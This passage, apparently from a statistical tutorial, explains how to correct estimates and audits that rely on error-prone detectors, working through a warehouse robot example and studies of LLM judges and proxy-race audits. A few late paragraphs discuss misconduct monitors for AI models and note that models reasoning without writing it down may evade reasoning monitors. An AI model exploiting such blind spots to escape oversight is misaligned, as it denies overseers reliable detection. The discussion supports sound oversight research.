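| Misclassification SIMEX | Sensitivity and specificity | Only with separate error rates for each level |

SIMEX requires less information than regression calibration, and that information transfers more easily between settings. When the robot moved to the second warehouse, the posteriors changed but the detector's sensitivity and specificity did not. Engineers could therefore use the old error rates to correct a rule learned from new demonstrations there, whereas regression calibration would require new labels.

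But regression calibration also supplies the posterior that belongs in the corrected rule, whereas SIMEX supplies only the weights. A corrected weight of 1 on "spill ahead" describes how the expert responds to real spills. If the engineers apply that weight to raw readings instead of the posterior, the robot will slow for every report, even where only 36% of reports are real. Spicker and Wallace could use regression calibration for treatment rules because it supplies this posterior.

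If engineers have no labels, but their measurements are continuous and the error is purely random, they can run regression calibration and SIMEX with an assumed error variance, as *Sensitivity analysis for random measurement error using regression calibration and simulation-extrapolation* describes. They can then vary the assumed variance to see how much the result depends on it.

The same approach works for the robot's single-input rule. Suppose the engineers know only that the detector reports a spill in 26% of situations and that the fitted weight is 0.665. If they assume that sensitivity and specificity are both 0.95, the corrected weight is 0.80. If both are 0.90, the weight is 1, and if both are 0.85, it is 1.38. A weight above 1 is impossible here, so 0.85 cannot be right if the error is non-differential. The expert does respond to spills, but the strength of the response remains uncertain.

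Zhao and Wang's recent variant of SIMEX avoids simulation. They calculate directly how the average outcome in each category would change at higher powers of the matrix, then extrapolate those averages. This saves refitting the rule hundreds of times. The method also requires the true share of cases in each category, which they estimate from repeated measurements. If the rule contains other variables, the calculation is exact only for additive linear models in which neither the error rates nor the category shares vary with those variables. The warehouse doesn't meet these conditions, since spills are more common near the station.

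Engineers who know the matrix and the shares could also skip the extrapolation and solve for the true averages directly. For the single-input rule, this means dividing 0.665 by PPV + NPV − 1, which gives exactly 1, while the quadratic curve gave 0.92. Zhao and Wang warn that the direct solution can greatly magnify small estimation errors and produce impossible averages. In a warehouse where 2% of situations contain a spill, for example, the engineers would divide by 0.15, which makes every sampling error in the weight more than six times as large.

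Both methods are easiest to use with standard regression models. The R package described in *simex-package* (Lederer, Seibold and Küchenhoff, 2019) applies SIMEX to linear, logistic and several other kinds of regression, but its list does not include decision trees. SIMEX is awkward to use with trees because adding errors can change the questions in a tree, leaving no single number to extrapolate. Engineers could fix the questions in advance and correct only the averages in each group, but they would have to choose the questions some other way.

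Less guidance is available for flexible models, which can take many shapes. *Methods for Adjusting for Covariate Measurement Error in Flexible Modeling* (Thiébaut, Perperoglou and colleagues, August 2026) describes the design of a blinded simulation study to compare corrections in these models.

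## Corrections that use a hand-checked sample

Regression calibration and SIMEX use trusted labels only to describe how the detector errs. Engineers can also include those labels directly in the analysis, alongside the detector's readings. Some of the methods that do this require no assumptions about the errors, but engineers must know how each labelled case was chosen.

### Drawing the validation sample

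If engineers label a random sample of situations, they can estimate the detector's sensitivity and specificity, and the posteriors, without further adjustment. But a random sample is inefficient, because only about two of 100 labelled situations would be spills that the detector missed.

Suppose the engineers instead label half of the situations with a reported spill and a tenth of the others. From 1,000 situations, they would label about 130 reports, 90 of them real, and 74 situations without a report, two of which contain a spill. Without weights, the detector appears to have caught 90 of 92 spills, a sensitivity of 0.98, and correctly reported nothing on 72 of 112 dry floors, a specificity of 0.64. Both figures are wrong because reports are overrepresented in the sample. Counting each labelled report twice and each other labelled case ten times gives 180 of 200 spills and 720 of 800 dry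 floors, or 0.9 for both measures. The engineers don't need these weights for the posteriors, which they calculate separately for reports and non-reports.

Choosing cases by their true value has the opposite effect. If engineers stage 100 spills and 100 dry floors, they get the right sensitivity and specificity, but 90% of the spill reports in that sample will be real instead of 69%.

Sometimes the only labels come from another setting. Christensen and colleagues mention a study in which researchers inferred the race of charitable donors from their names and measured the classifier's accuracy on North Carolina voter records, which list ethnicity but not donations. Such a sample can supply error rates if they are the same in both settings, but it cannot show whether the errors are related to the outcome.

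Testing for differential error requires labelled cases that also record the outcome. TeBlunthuis and colleagues recommend fitting a model that predicts the detector's reading from the true concept and the rule's other inputs, then adding the outcome as another predictor. If the outcome significantly improves the fit, the error is differential. This test could detect the false alarms caused by loose packaging.

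### Inverting the misclassification matrix

The simplest correction reverses the calculation of the bias. The fitted weights b equal Var(W)⁻¹ Cov(W, C) β, where W is the list of readings and C the true concepts, so Dias and colleagues recover the true weights with

β = [Var(W)⁻¹ Cov(W, C)]⁻¹ b.

Engineers can calculate Var(W) from the recorded readings and Cov(W, C) from the error rates. The robot's detector has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.9 and reports a spill in 26% of situations, so 20% of situations must contain one. The reading's covariance with the true spill is then (0.9 + 0.9 − 1) × 0.16 = 0.128. Location's covariance with the reading is 0.0768, so its covariance with the true spill is 0.0768 / 0.8 = 0.096. With these numbers, the formula gives the expert's weights of 1 and 0.

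The correction therefore needs only two error rates, which can come from another site. But dividing by 0.8 is correct only if the detector's errors do not depend on location. Dias and colleagues' version for several variables ignores correlations between the variables, so it would raise the robot's spill weight only to 0.86 and leave the false weight of 0.24 on the wash station.

The constant also needs correcting, which Dias and colleagues found crucial in their simulations. In the robot's single-input rule, the fitted constant is 0.027, although the expert never slows on a dry floor. The corrected constant is the expert's average action minus the corrected weight times the average posterior, which is 0.2 − 1 × 0.2 = 0.

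When the concept is the outcome, the divisor is sensitivity + specificity − 1, instead of the PPV + NPV − 1 used for a single input. Suppose an engineer asks how much more common spills are near the wash station than elsewhere. The detector reports a spill in 50% of situations near the station and 14.7% elsewhere, a difference of 0.353. Dividing that by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 0.8 here, gives the true difference of 0.441. Policy designers face the same case when software extracts the expert's actions from video, because the recorded action is then also a detector's reading.

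### Modelling truth, reading and outcome together

TeBlunthuis and colleagues propose a method that can handle differential error. It combines three models: how common the concept is, how the detector errs, and how the outcome depends on the true concept. For a situation without a trusted label, the probability of the recorded data is a sum over both possible truths:

P(W, A | L) = Σₛ P(s | L) × P(W | s, L, A) × P(A | s, L),

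where s is 1 for a spill and 0 for none, W is the reading, L is location and A is the expert's action. For a labelled situation, only the term for the known truth remains. A computer then searches for the parameter values that make all the data, labelled and unlabelled, most probable.

The middle term lets the error depend on the action. In the example where loose packaging caused every false alarm, the standard correction gave an impossible weight of 1.46. The labelled cases would show that, on dry floors, the detector reports a spill exactly when the expert slows. The joint model can then estimate that there is a spill in 69% of the 260 situations with both a report and slowing, in all 20 with slowing but no report, and in none of the other 720. This gives 200 spills, all of which the expert slowed for, and 800 dry floors, on 10% of which the expert slowed. The weight is then 1 − 0.1 =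 0.9, which is the true value.

TeBlunthuis and colleagues compared this method with several others in simulations with 1,000 to 10,000 cases, of which 100 to 400 had trusted labels. The table shows which methods' estimates approached the true weight.

| Method | Input, unrelated errors | Input, errors related to the outcome | Outcome, unrelated errors | Outcome, errors related to an input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
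| Regression calibration | Yes | No | Not designed for this | Not designed for this |
| Multiple imputation | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Likelihood based only on published accuracy figures | No | No | No | No |
| Joint likelihood | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Trusted labels alone | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Multiple imputation fills in the missing true values many times using a model that includes the outcome, analyses each completed dataset, and pools the results. The paper's overview table lists it as suitable for unrelated errors in an outcome, but the method's estimates stayed biased in that simulation.

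Estimates from the trusted labels alone were never biased, but they were usually less precise than estimates from the joint likelihood. When errors in the outcome were related to an input, however, the joint likelihood did much better than the trusted labels alone only in large datasets. It also needs a correct model of the errors, which is easier to write for simulated errors than for those of a real camera. TeBlunthuis and colleagues therefore advise researchers to analyse the trusted labels first and to use automated labels only if the answer is too imprecise.

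### Subtracting an estimate of the bias

When errors are rare, engineers can estimate the bias and subtract it. Battaglia and colleagues do this for a misread input using F, the share of all cases that are false positives. Their corrected weights are

b + F × b(spill) × (first column of Var(W)⁻¹),

if the first variable in W is the misread one. The validation sample can be far smaller than the main dataset. In the simulation where only about 5% of the uncorrected 95% intervals contained the true weight, 1,000 labels for 25,000 cases raised that share to nearly 95%. The corrected intervals were also much narrower than those from the 1,000 labels alone.

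The robot's detector makes too many errors for this formula. With F = 0.08, the formula raises the spill weight from 0.57 to 0.84 and lowers the station weight from 0.24 to 0.14. It also assumes that the errors, counted as +1 for a false alarm and −1 for a miss, are uncorrelated with the other inputs. Near the station, 16 false alarms and 16 misses cancel out, but elsewhere there are 64 false alarms and only four misses. The errors are therefore correlated with location, even though location does not affect them for a given true label.

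Christensen and colleagues estimate the bias by simulation instead. An ordinary bootstrap cannot reveal the bias, because resampling the recorded readings adds no new errors.

1. For each case, draw an artificial truth and an artificial reading that disagree as often as the detector's estimated error rates imply.
2. Generate an outcome from the artificial truth, using the weights from the original fit.
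3. Refit the rule to the artificial readings and record how far the weights move.
4. Repeat many times with slightly different error rates, to reflect the small validation sample, and subtract the average movement from the original weights.

A simpler version treats the recorded readings as the truth and adds errors to them, much as SIMEX does. One simulation had a concept related to another input, 16,000 cases, 1,000 labels for estimating the error rates, and false positives and false negatives at 0.8% each. The simpler version's 95% intervals contained the true weight 62% of the time, compared with 95% for the full method, which also adjusts for rare concepts. The uncorrected intervals never contained the true weight.

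The researchers then applied their method to 16,315 job postings from hotels and restaurants in San Diego, where a language model had labelled 2.4% as remote. They used a rate of 0.9% of all postings for false positives and the same rate for false negatives. With the correction, the estimated association between remote work and log wages rose from 0.65 (95% interval 0.60 to 0.70) to 0.90 (0.75 to 1.06).

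Even that correction may be too small, because false positives at this rate would make more than a third of the "remote" labels wrong. Dividing the original estimate by PPV + NPV − 1 (about 0.62) gives about 1.05, close to the top of the corrected interval.

### Relying on the sampling design

The corrections above can fail if engineers misjudge how the detector errs. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, avoid this risk by relying on how researchers chose the cases to label. Their method, design-based supervised learning, was developed for a concept that is the outcome. It replaces the outcome in each case with

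Ỹ = g + (R / π) × (Y − g),

where g is a prediction of the true value from the reading and other recorded variables, R is 1 if the case has a trusted label and 0 if not, π is the probability of choosing the case for labelling, and Y is the trusted label. Researchers split the data into parts and train the predictor for each part on labels from the others, so that no case's own label influences its prediction.

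Suppose engineers label a random tenth of the robot's situations and use the readings as predictions. A labelled false alarm gets the value 1 + 10 × (0 − 1) = −9, and a labelled miss gets 0 + 10 × (1 − 0) = 10. All other cases keep their readings. A single situation cannot have −9 spills, but the totals are right on average. Away from the station, 64 of the 100 reports are false alarms, and the detector misses four spills. On average, labelling a tenth of these mistakes lowers the total by 64 and raises it by 4, leaving 40, the true number of spills.

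The design-based estimate works whatever causes the detector's errors. If wet-looking tiles caused all the false alarms near the station, dividing the difference in reported rates by 0.8 would give 0.81, while the design-based estimate would still average the true value, 0.44. A poor detector makes the design-based estimate less precise but does not bias it.

Every case must have a known, non-zero chance of selection. Labels from another warehouse cannot meet this condition, because no situation in the first warehouse could have been selected. Egami and colleagues acknowledge that the method excludes such cases.

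When an input is misread, engineers have to correct the averages that least squares uses rather than replace the reading with Ỹ. Extreme values such as −9 and 10 greatly increase the variance of Ỹ, and the robot's single-input weight would shrink to 0.15. With the readings, the averages are 0.26 for "spill", 0.16 for "spill × location" and 0.18 for "spill × action". The labelled cases show that the first is 0.06 too high, the second is right and the third is 0.02 too low. Least squares with the corrected averages gives weights of 1 and 0. Egami and colleagues extend their method to a broad range of estimators defined by averages of this kind.

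Prediction-powered inference uses the same idea. It starts from an estimate based on all the predictions and adjusts it by the error observed in the labelled sample. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (Zhang and Martinez, 2025) groups it with design-based supervised learning because both rely for their validity on how the sample was drawn rather than on a model of the errors.

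| Method | Misread input | Misread outcome | Can the labels come from elsewhere? | Main assumption about the errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix inversion | Yes | Yes | Yes, if error rates are the same | Unrelated to the outcome and other inputs |
| Joint likelihood | Yes | Yes | Only if the error model still holds | The error model is correct |
| Bias correction or bootstrap | Yes | No | Yes, if error rates are the same | Rare and uncorrelated with other inputs |
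| Design-based and prediction-powered methods | Yes, by correcting averages | Yes | No | None |

### Trading bias for variance

Removing bias usually makes an estimate less precise. The next table compares four ways to estimate how much more common spills are near the wash station, using 1,000 situations and 100 randomly sampled labels. The true difference is 0.44. The last column is the root-mean-square error, which combines bias with variation between samples.

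| Method | Average estimate | Standard error | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected readings | 0.35 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| Trusted labels alone | 0.44 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Readings divided by estimated sensitivity + specificity − 1 | 0.44 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Design-based, with posteriors as predictions | 0.44 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

The bias in the uncorrected readings is about as large as the chance variation in the trusted labels. Dividing by the error rates is slightly more precise than the design-based method, but only because it assumes, correctly in this example, that errors don't depend on location.

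The best estimate to use depends on the amount of data. If engineers label a tenth of the situations, the uncorrected readings have a smaller typical error than the design-based estimate when there are fewer than about 380 situations in total. With 10,000 situations, the typical error of the uncorrected readings is still 0.09, while that of the design-based estimate falls to 0.02.

In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured this trade-off on real text. They took 37 labelling tasks from social science, such as judging whether a sentence in a party manifesto was economically right-wing, and collected 13 million labels from 18 language models. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups, always with the labelled concept as the outcome, once using human labels and once using the models' labels.

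When human labels showed no significant difference, the models' labels showed a significant difference in 26% to 33% of cases, depending on the model. Replacing some of the models' labels with human ones, without further correction, still gave false positives in 30% to 40% of cases. Using 100 human labels alone gave a rate of about 10%. Design-based supervised learning and a related method, which collects more human labels where the model is likely to be wrong, reduced false positives to the intended level. But they raised the rate of missed real effects by up to 60 percentage points.

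A low false-positive rate is not enough to recommend a method. Random labels produced false positives only 8% of the time but missed 93% of real effects. A sample of 100 human labels also has little power to detect small differences. With 1,000 human labels alone, the average of the false-positive rate and the rate of missed effects fell to about 20%, compared with 31% to 50% for uncorrected model labels.

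Baumann and colleagues are more pessimistic about corrections than TeBlunthuis and colleagues, partly because the two studies tested different corrections. Design-based methods don't assume a model of the errors, so they lack the precision that the joint likelihood gains from assuming one. The studies also measured different things, and an estimate can be closer to the truth on average but still not reach statistical significance.

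Trying several detectors and choosing among them by their results can also produce false findings. Baumann and colleagues could get a significant result for 94% of the hypotheses where there was no real difference by choosing among the models and a few rewordings of the prompt. Engineers run a similar risk if they try several spill detectors and keep the one that gives the most sensible-looking rule. They should choose the detector before looking at the rule, or report the rules from every detector they tried.

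### When the trusted labels are wrong

All these methods treat the trusted labels as correct. Suppose a person labels the robot's situations with 95% accuracy, making mistakes unrelated to the detector's. Because dry floors are so common, many of the situations labeled as spills in the validation sample are really dry. The detector's sensitivity then appears to be 0.76 instead of 0.9, and the corrected single-input weight is 1.11 instead of 1.

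Mistakes that the person and the detector share can instead hide the detector's errors. If the person labels images from the robot's own camera, glare may hide 20 spills from both of them. The detector would then appear to have a sensitivity of 1, and no correction based on those labels could recover the missing spills.

Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, address a common compromise in which ordinary annotators label a sample and an expert reviews part of it. They apply the design-based correction twice:

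Ỹ = g + (R / π)(m − g) + (R V / (π ρ))(E − m).

Here E is the expert's label, m is a prediction of E from the annotators' labels and other recorded information, V indicates whether the expert reviewed the case, and ρ is the probability of that review. The middle term corrects the detector using the annotators' labels, and the last term corrects the annotators' labels using the expert's.

The expert can review mostly cases where annotators disagree, but must also review some where they agree, chosen with a known probability, because annotators can make the same mistake. The expert's label also has to be right, or at least define what the researchers want to measure.

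In simulations and tests on Wikipedia comments, this method had 10% to 17% lower typical error than using the expert's labels alone, provided the annotators' labels were informative. Since error usually shrinks with the square root of the sample size, getting the same reduction from expert labels alone would take roughly 23% to 45% more of them. The intervals contained the true value about as often as intended.

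Another approach, the latent class model, uses no trusted labels. It treats the truth as hidden and infers it from repeated judgments of the same item. In the simplest version, the number of "yes" answers follows one binomial distribution for true items and another for false ones. Three or more judgments per item are enough to estimate both error rates and the share of true items, if the judgments are better than chance and independent once the truth is known.

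Zhang and Martinez tested that independence with 52,500 judgments from seven language models, which decided whether answers to reasoning questions matched a reference answer. Each model judged every item ten times. If ρ now stands for the correlation between two judgments of one item, N judgments carry as much information as

N / [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

independent ones. On the set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the correlation was between 0.50 and 0.93, so ten judgments were worth only 1.07 to 1.81. The model that assumed independence underestimated the total error rate in all 42 combinations of model, prompt and question set. Its 95% intervals for the rate of wrongly accepted answers never contained the value from human labels.

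Their remedy treats the correlation as an additional unknown and needs at least five judgments per item. On the balanced set, it raised the intervals' coverage to 90% for both the share of correct answers and the rate of wrong acceptances. It cannot work if all judgments of an item are identical, so it cannot be used with a detector that always gives the same reading for the same image.

### Applying the corrections to a policy

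The studies above corrected regressions on text, job postings and simulated data. To use the same methods for a robot's policy, engineers would have to plan the labelling before collecting the demonstrations. They could randomly select which situations a person inspects, with a higher probability for rare combinations such as a report away from the wash station. They would need to log each situation's selection probability, all the readings and the expert's action. The person should inspect the floor instead of the camera image.

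Consecutive frames tend to repeat the same errors, so engineers should sample whole approaches to a patch of floor and calculate the margin of error from the variation between approaches. If a policy uses several detected concepts, engineers also need labels for all of them in the same situations to see whether the detectors fail together. The joint likelihood becomes harder to compute as concepts are added, because each unlabelled yes/no concept doubles the number of possible combinations, which reaches 1,024 with ten concepts.

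After this correction, as after SIMEX, the robot also needs the posteriors to choose actions from readings, but here engineers can estimate them from the same labels. Once the robot acts on the new rule, it may meet different situations than the expert did. A design-based estimate covers only the situations engineers sampled from, so they would have to keep labelling a small random share of new situations after deployment.

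## What overseers wrongly conclude from readings

After the engineers have fitted the rule, overseers use the detector's readings to check that the robot obeys safety policy, track how common spills are, compare sites and decide what to change. Their conclusions can be wrong even if the robot's rule is right, because they often rely on the robot's own detector to know what is happening in the warehouse.

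### A perfect compliance score

Suppose a company requires its robots to slow down for spills, and one robot slows whenever its detector reports a spill. A safety officer reviews 1,000 logged situations and finds that the robot slowed in all 260 with a reported spill, so the compliance rate appears to be 100%. In fact there were 200 spills and the robot slowed for 180 of them, so the true rate is 90%. The log does not show the 20 missed spills, and the officer counts the 80 needless slowdowns as successes.

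This audit would give 100% no matter how bad the detector was. It can find software faults that stop the rule from acting on its readings, but it provides no evidence about real spills. For the same reason, if a developer trains a language model until an automated grader approves its answers, the developer learns little from that grader's approval rate.

With a different rule, the same audit can give too low a score. The tree that slows only for reported spills near the wash station would score 62% (160 of 260), although it slows for 72% of the real spills (144 of 200).

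Using a second detector creates another problem. Suppose the officer installs a camera whose detector also has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.9, with errors unrelated to the robot's. It reports 180 of the real spills, and the robot slowed for 162 of those. It also raises 80 false alarms, and the robot slowed for only eight of those. The robot slows whenever its own detector reports a spill, but it now appears to comply in 170 of 260 cases, or 65%, because most of the second detector's false alarms are counted as the robot's failures.

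Running the same detector again cannot replace running a second one. Zhang and Martinez estimate that, on their balanced set of questions, even unlimited repeated verdicts from one language model would have been worth at most two independent verdicts.

### How often spills happen

The detector reports a spill in 26% of situations, although only 20% contain one. If θ is the true share of situations with a spill, the reported share p is the sum of the true and false alarms:

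p = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ) = 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.26.

Solving for θ gives

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1) = (0.26 − 0.1) / 0.8 = 0.20.

This is the Rogan-Gladen correction, published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Its divisor, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is called Youden's J. Dividing by it also corrected the comparison of spill rates near the wash station and elsewhere.

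Uncorrected reports also understate change. If a cleaning campaign halved the frequency of spills from 20% to 10%, reports would fall only from 26% to 18%, because the detector would still raise false alarms on 10% of dry floors. The total can also be correct even when the detector is bad. If spills stayed at 20% but sensitivity fell to 0.6, the detector would report 120 real spills and 80 false ones in 1,000 situations, which matches the true rate of 20% even though the detector misses 40% of the spills.

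The correction can also fix the officer's audit with the second camera. That camera reported a spill in 65.4% of the robot's 260 stops, and (0.654 − 0.1) / 0.8 = 0.692, so about 180 stops were for real spills. The same formula gives 200 spills across all 1,000 situations. The compliance rate is therefore 180/200, or 90%. The correction works here only because the two detectors' errors are unrelated.

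Companies now face the same problem when they use one language model, called a judge, to grade another's answers. The judge is a detector for the concept "this answer is correct". *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) criticizes the common practice of reporting the share of answers that the judge passes. In the paper's example, a judge passes 90% of correct answers and 30% of incorrect ones, so its pass rate overstates a model's accuracy below 75% and understates it above 75%. A model that is right 50% of the time would score 60%, and one that is right 90% of the time would score 84%, so a 40-point gap in accuracy would appear as 24 points.

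### Weak detectors and rare concepts

Dividing by J magnifies every error in the other numbers. Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance of the corrected share:

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × specificity × (1 − specificity)/m₀ + θ² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity)/m₁] / J²,

where n is the number of situations without trusted labels, m₀ the number of labelled dry floors and m₁ the number of labelled spills. The first term is ordinary sampling error, and the other two come from uncertainty about the detector.

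With 1,000 situations and 100 labels of each kind, the robot's corrected share is 20%, with a 95% margin of about ±7 percentage points. If sensitivity and specificity were both 0.6, J would be 0.2 and the margin would be ±42 points, so the estimate would rule out almost nothing. If engineers also underestimated this weaker detector's specificity by five points, the formula would give an impossible share of −7%. At J = 0, the detector is equally likely to report a spill whether or not there is one, so the correction has no solution, which is why *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) excludes this case.

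The smallest judge that Zhang and Martinez tested was a weak detector under one set of instructions, accepting 79% of wrong answers and about 88% of right ones. Correcting its pass rate for these errors would multiply every sampling error by about 11.

Engineers can reduce the margin by choosing which cases to label. For the robot, uncertainty about specificity contributes 16 times as much variance as uncertainty about sensitivity, because most floors are dry. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling about ten cases of each kind first, then using the results to decide how to split the remaining labels. Labelling 160 dry floors and 40 spills instead of 100 of each would reduce the robot's margin to about ±6 points.

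When a concept is rare, even a good detector can flag it far more often than it occurs. Suppose an AI company runs a monitor that flags misconduct by its models, with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.99, and that one transcript in 1,000 contains misconduct. The monitor flags 1.09% of transcripts, about 11 times the true rate. The company could correct this rate for the monitor's errors, but overestimating specificity by 0.1 percentage points would double the corrected rate, and underestimating it by the same amount would make the rate negative. Measuring specificity that precisely would take about 38,000 harmless transcripts with trusted labels.

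A monitor's sensitivity may also change as models change. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports a growing concern at Anthropic that monitors reading a model's outputs and written reasoning will catch fewer problems, because models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Fewer flags could then mean less misconduct or a less sensitive monitor.

### Comparing two sites

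Two warehouses each have spills in 20% of situations, and both of their detectors have a sensitivity of 0.9. Specificity is 0.95 at the first warehouse and 0.85 at the second, where the floor is shinier. The detectors report spills in 0.18 + 0.05 × 0.8 = 22% of situations at the first warehouse and 0.18 + 0.15 × 0.8 = 30% at the second. A manager comparing these rates would conclude that the second warehouse has a cleaning problem.

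Correction can make this worse. If the company pools labelled cases from both sites, it estimates a specificity of 0.90, and the Rogan-Gladen formula turns 22% and 30% into 15% and 25%, which widens the gap from 8 to 10 percentage points. The table compares this method with other ways of estimating the gap, assuming 1,000 unlabelled situations and a random sample of 200 labelled ones at each site.

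| Method | Average estimate of the gap | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Raw reports | 8 points | ±4 |
| Rogan-Gladen, shared error rates | 10 points | ±5 |
| Rogan-Gladen, each site's own error rates | 0 | ±9 |
| Trusted labels alone | 0 | ±8 |
| Each site's own posteriors, applied to its readings | 0 | ±6 |

The two wrong methods also have the smallest margins. Among the others, Rogan-Gladen does slightly worse than not using the detector, because it uses the labels only to estimate the detector's error rates and ignores how many of the labelled situations contained a spill. It is more useful when the labels come from staged spills or from another place where the detector has the same error rates.

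Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found the same failure with real judges. Two language models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, answered biology questions from a benchmark with known answers, and two other models judged their responses. Gemma was actually ahead by 4.8 percentage points. In the judges' raw verdicts, it trailed by 12.7 and 11.5 points, and after correction with shared error rates, it trailed by 33.0 and 21.8. All four 95% intervals excluded zero, so each result appeared to be strong evidence that Qwen was better.

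The judges were much worse at grading Gemma's answers than Qwen's, with J values of 0.09 and 0.18 for Gemma and 0.38 and 0.53 for Qwen. Using separate error rates for each model removed the false confidence but widened the intervals to about 100 points. A version of prediction-powered inference got the direction right but put Gemma's lead at 13 to 15 points.

These results limit an argument that Lee and colleagues make for the Rogan-Gladen correction. They point out that it stays valid when the share of correct answers differs between the labelled and unlabelled cases, whereas some other corrections do not. That holds if the judge's verdict depends only on whether an answer is correct, but a judge may also respond to a model's style, just as a spill detector responds to a shiny floor.

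Fiedler recommends estimating J separately for each model and distrusting shared error rates if the values differ. Similar values are only weak evidence that shared rates are safe to use. On mathematics questions, the two models were almost equally accurate and the difference in J was not statistically significant, but correction with shared rates still put Gemma 6 to 9 points behind. Even equal values of J do not guarantee equal error rates. A site with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.85 has the same J as one with those figures reversed, but if spills occurred in 20% of situations, the first would report them in 31% and the second in 21%.

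### When the detector guesses who people are

Fairness audits often compare groups without knowing who belongs to each group. American lenders generally may not ask applicants for non-mortgage credit about their race, so regulators have inferred it from surnames and addresses. Some insurance regulators are considering similar methods.

In *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026) tested such an audit on 1.85 million voters in North Carolina, where people can state their race when they register. They assigned each voter the average car insurance premium for their age, gender and ZIP code, then inferred race from first name, surname and location. The table shows how much more each group paid per month than White voters.

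| Group | Self-reported race | Effect of mixing groups alone | Inferred race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | $2.66 | $1.71 | $3.42 |
| Hispanic | $3.55 | $2.52 | $3.32 |
| Asian | $2.04 | $1.68 | $1.77 |

For the middle column, the researchers replaced each person's premium with the average for their self-reported group, then compared groups by inferred race. This isolates how much misclassification alone shrinks the measured gap. About 22% of the people labelled Black were White, and 11% of those labelled White were Black, so the two averages moved closer together.

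With actual premiums, the estimated gap between Black and White voters was instead too large. The classifier and insurers both use location, so a White person in a mostly Black area is more likely to be labelled Black and also tends to pay that area's premiums. The error is therefore differential, and the resulting bias outweighed the attenuation for Black voters but not for Hispanic or Asian voters. After controlling for age, gender and the area's income, poverty and unemployment, the gap for Black voters was still larger with inferred race ($2.27) than with self-reported race ($1.74).

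An auditor who knew only how often the classifier mixed up the groups would expect that its errors had shrunk the measured gap. Scaling the $3.42 up to compensate would give about $5.30, twice the true figure. The distortion may be smaller in real insurance data, because the premiums in this study varied only with location, age and gender, which gave location unusual influence.

The classifier's apparent accuracy also depends on which measure an auditor reads. Xin and colleagues report 73.9% for Black voters, but this is the share of people labelled Black who were Black. By their counts, the classifier labelled only 65% of the Black voters as Black.

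### Deleting a concept that looks irrelevant

An overseer reads the warehouse tree and sees that the robot slows for reported spills only near the wash station. The overseer knows that the station is harmless and asks the engineers to delete the wash-station concept. After refitting, the robot slows for every report, because 69% of all reports are real. The average cost per situation rises from 0.136 to 0.150 because the tree can no longer use location to separate probable spills from probable false alarms.

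The overseer might still think the repair had worked, because the robot now drives through fewer spills and the extra stops that raise the cost are less noticeable. Testing the deletion on the linear policy would also mislead the overseer, since location never changed that policy's actions.

At the second site, where spills are unrelated to location, the deletion would instead reduce the cost. Engineers can tell which case applies by labelling the reports on which the two rules disagree. At the first site, labelling about 50 reports made away from the station would normally be enough to show that fewer than half are real, and therefore that the tree costs less.

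If the overseer objects to location appearing in the rule, the engineers can leave it out of the rule and use it only to calculate the probability of a spill, which keeps the cost at 0.136. Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard (2024), in *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes*, similarly argue for modelling the error instead of deleting a variable. In their simulated example, a model predicts crime from arrest records, which also depend on how heavily the police patrol each area. Dropping the policing variable would make the predictions more accurate, but modelling how crimes lead to arrests improves them further. The errors in their example are in the outcome, and the method needs good prior knowledge of how they arise.

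### When people correct the readings

Overseers may expect to fix a detector's mistakes by having someone correct its readings while the policy runs. Experiments usually make these corrections with the true values, but no supervisor can be that accurate. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, compared perfect corrections with more realistic ones. They had a concept bottleneck model classify generated pictures of two types of fictional robot, which differ in features such as head shape and whether they have knees. The realistic corrections came from a simulated expert, which was right about each feature 80% of the time, and a language model, which was right about 80% of the time overall.

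| Uncertain readings open to correction per picture | Perfect corrector | Simulated expert | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.5% | 84.5% | 84.5% |
| Up to one | 91.8% | 88.6% | 83.9% |
| Up to three | 91.8% | 86.6% | 83.5% |
| All | 92.0% | 86.0% | 83.6% |

An ordinary neural network without concepts was right 88% of the time, so the expert's corrections gave the concept model at most a slight advantage over it. Across this test and another with a less complete list of concepts, the expert's corrections achieved 42% of the gain from perfect corrections, and the language model's achieved 11%.

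The two correctors were about equally accurate on average, but they made mistakes on different concepts. The detector could not recognize knees, so its knee reading needed correcting most often, and the language model could not recognize knees either. When Skirzyński and colleagues swapped only the two correctors' answers about knees, the gains from correction swapped too.

The expert's results got worse with more corrections, probably because the expert began to overrule readings that were already reliable. The warehouse shows how this happens. A reported spill near the wash station is real with probability 0.9. If a supervisor who is right 80% of the time, with errors unrelated to the detector's, looks at the floor and sees no spill, the probability is still

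(0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 0.69.

Overwriting the reading with "no spill" would send the robot through a spill more than two thirds of the time. The system should combine the reading with the correction, as Park's latent class model did when it allowed for mistaken corrections.

Replacing a detector's readings with true values can lower accuracy if the model relies on leakage. When the concept labels came from the vision-language model CLIP, replacing every uncertain reading with the true value reduced accuracy from 71.9% to 53.6%. Rounding the detector's own probabilities to yes or no caused a similar drop without changing any concept, which suggests that the lost information was in the exact probabilities. An overseer who saw only the drop might wrongly blame the person making the corrections.

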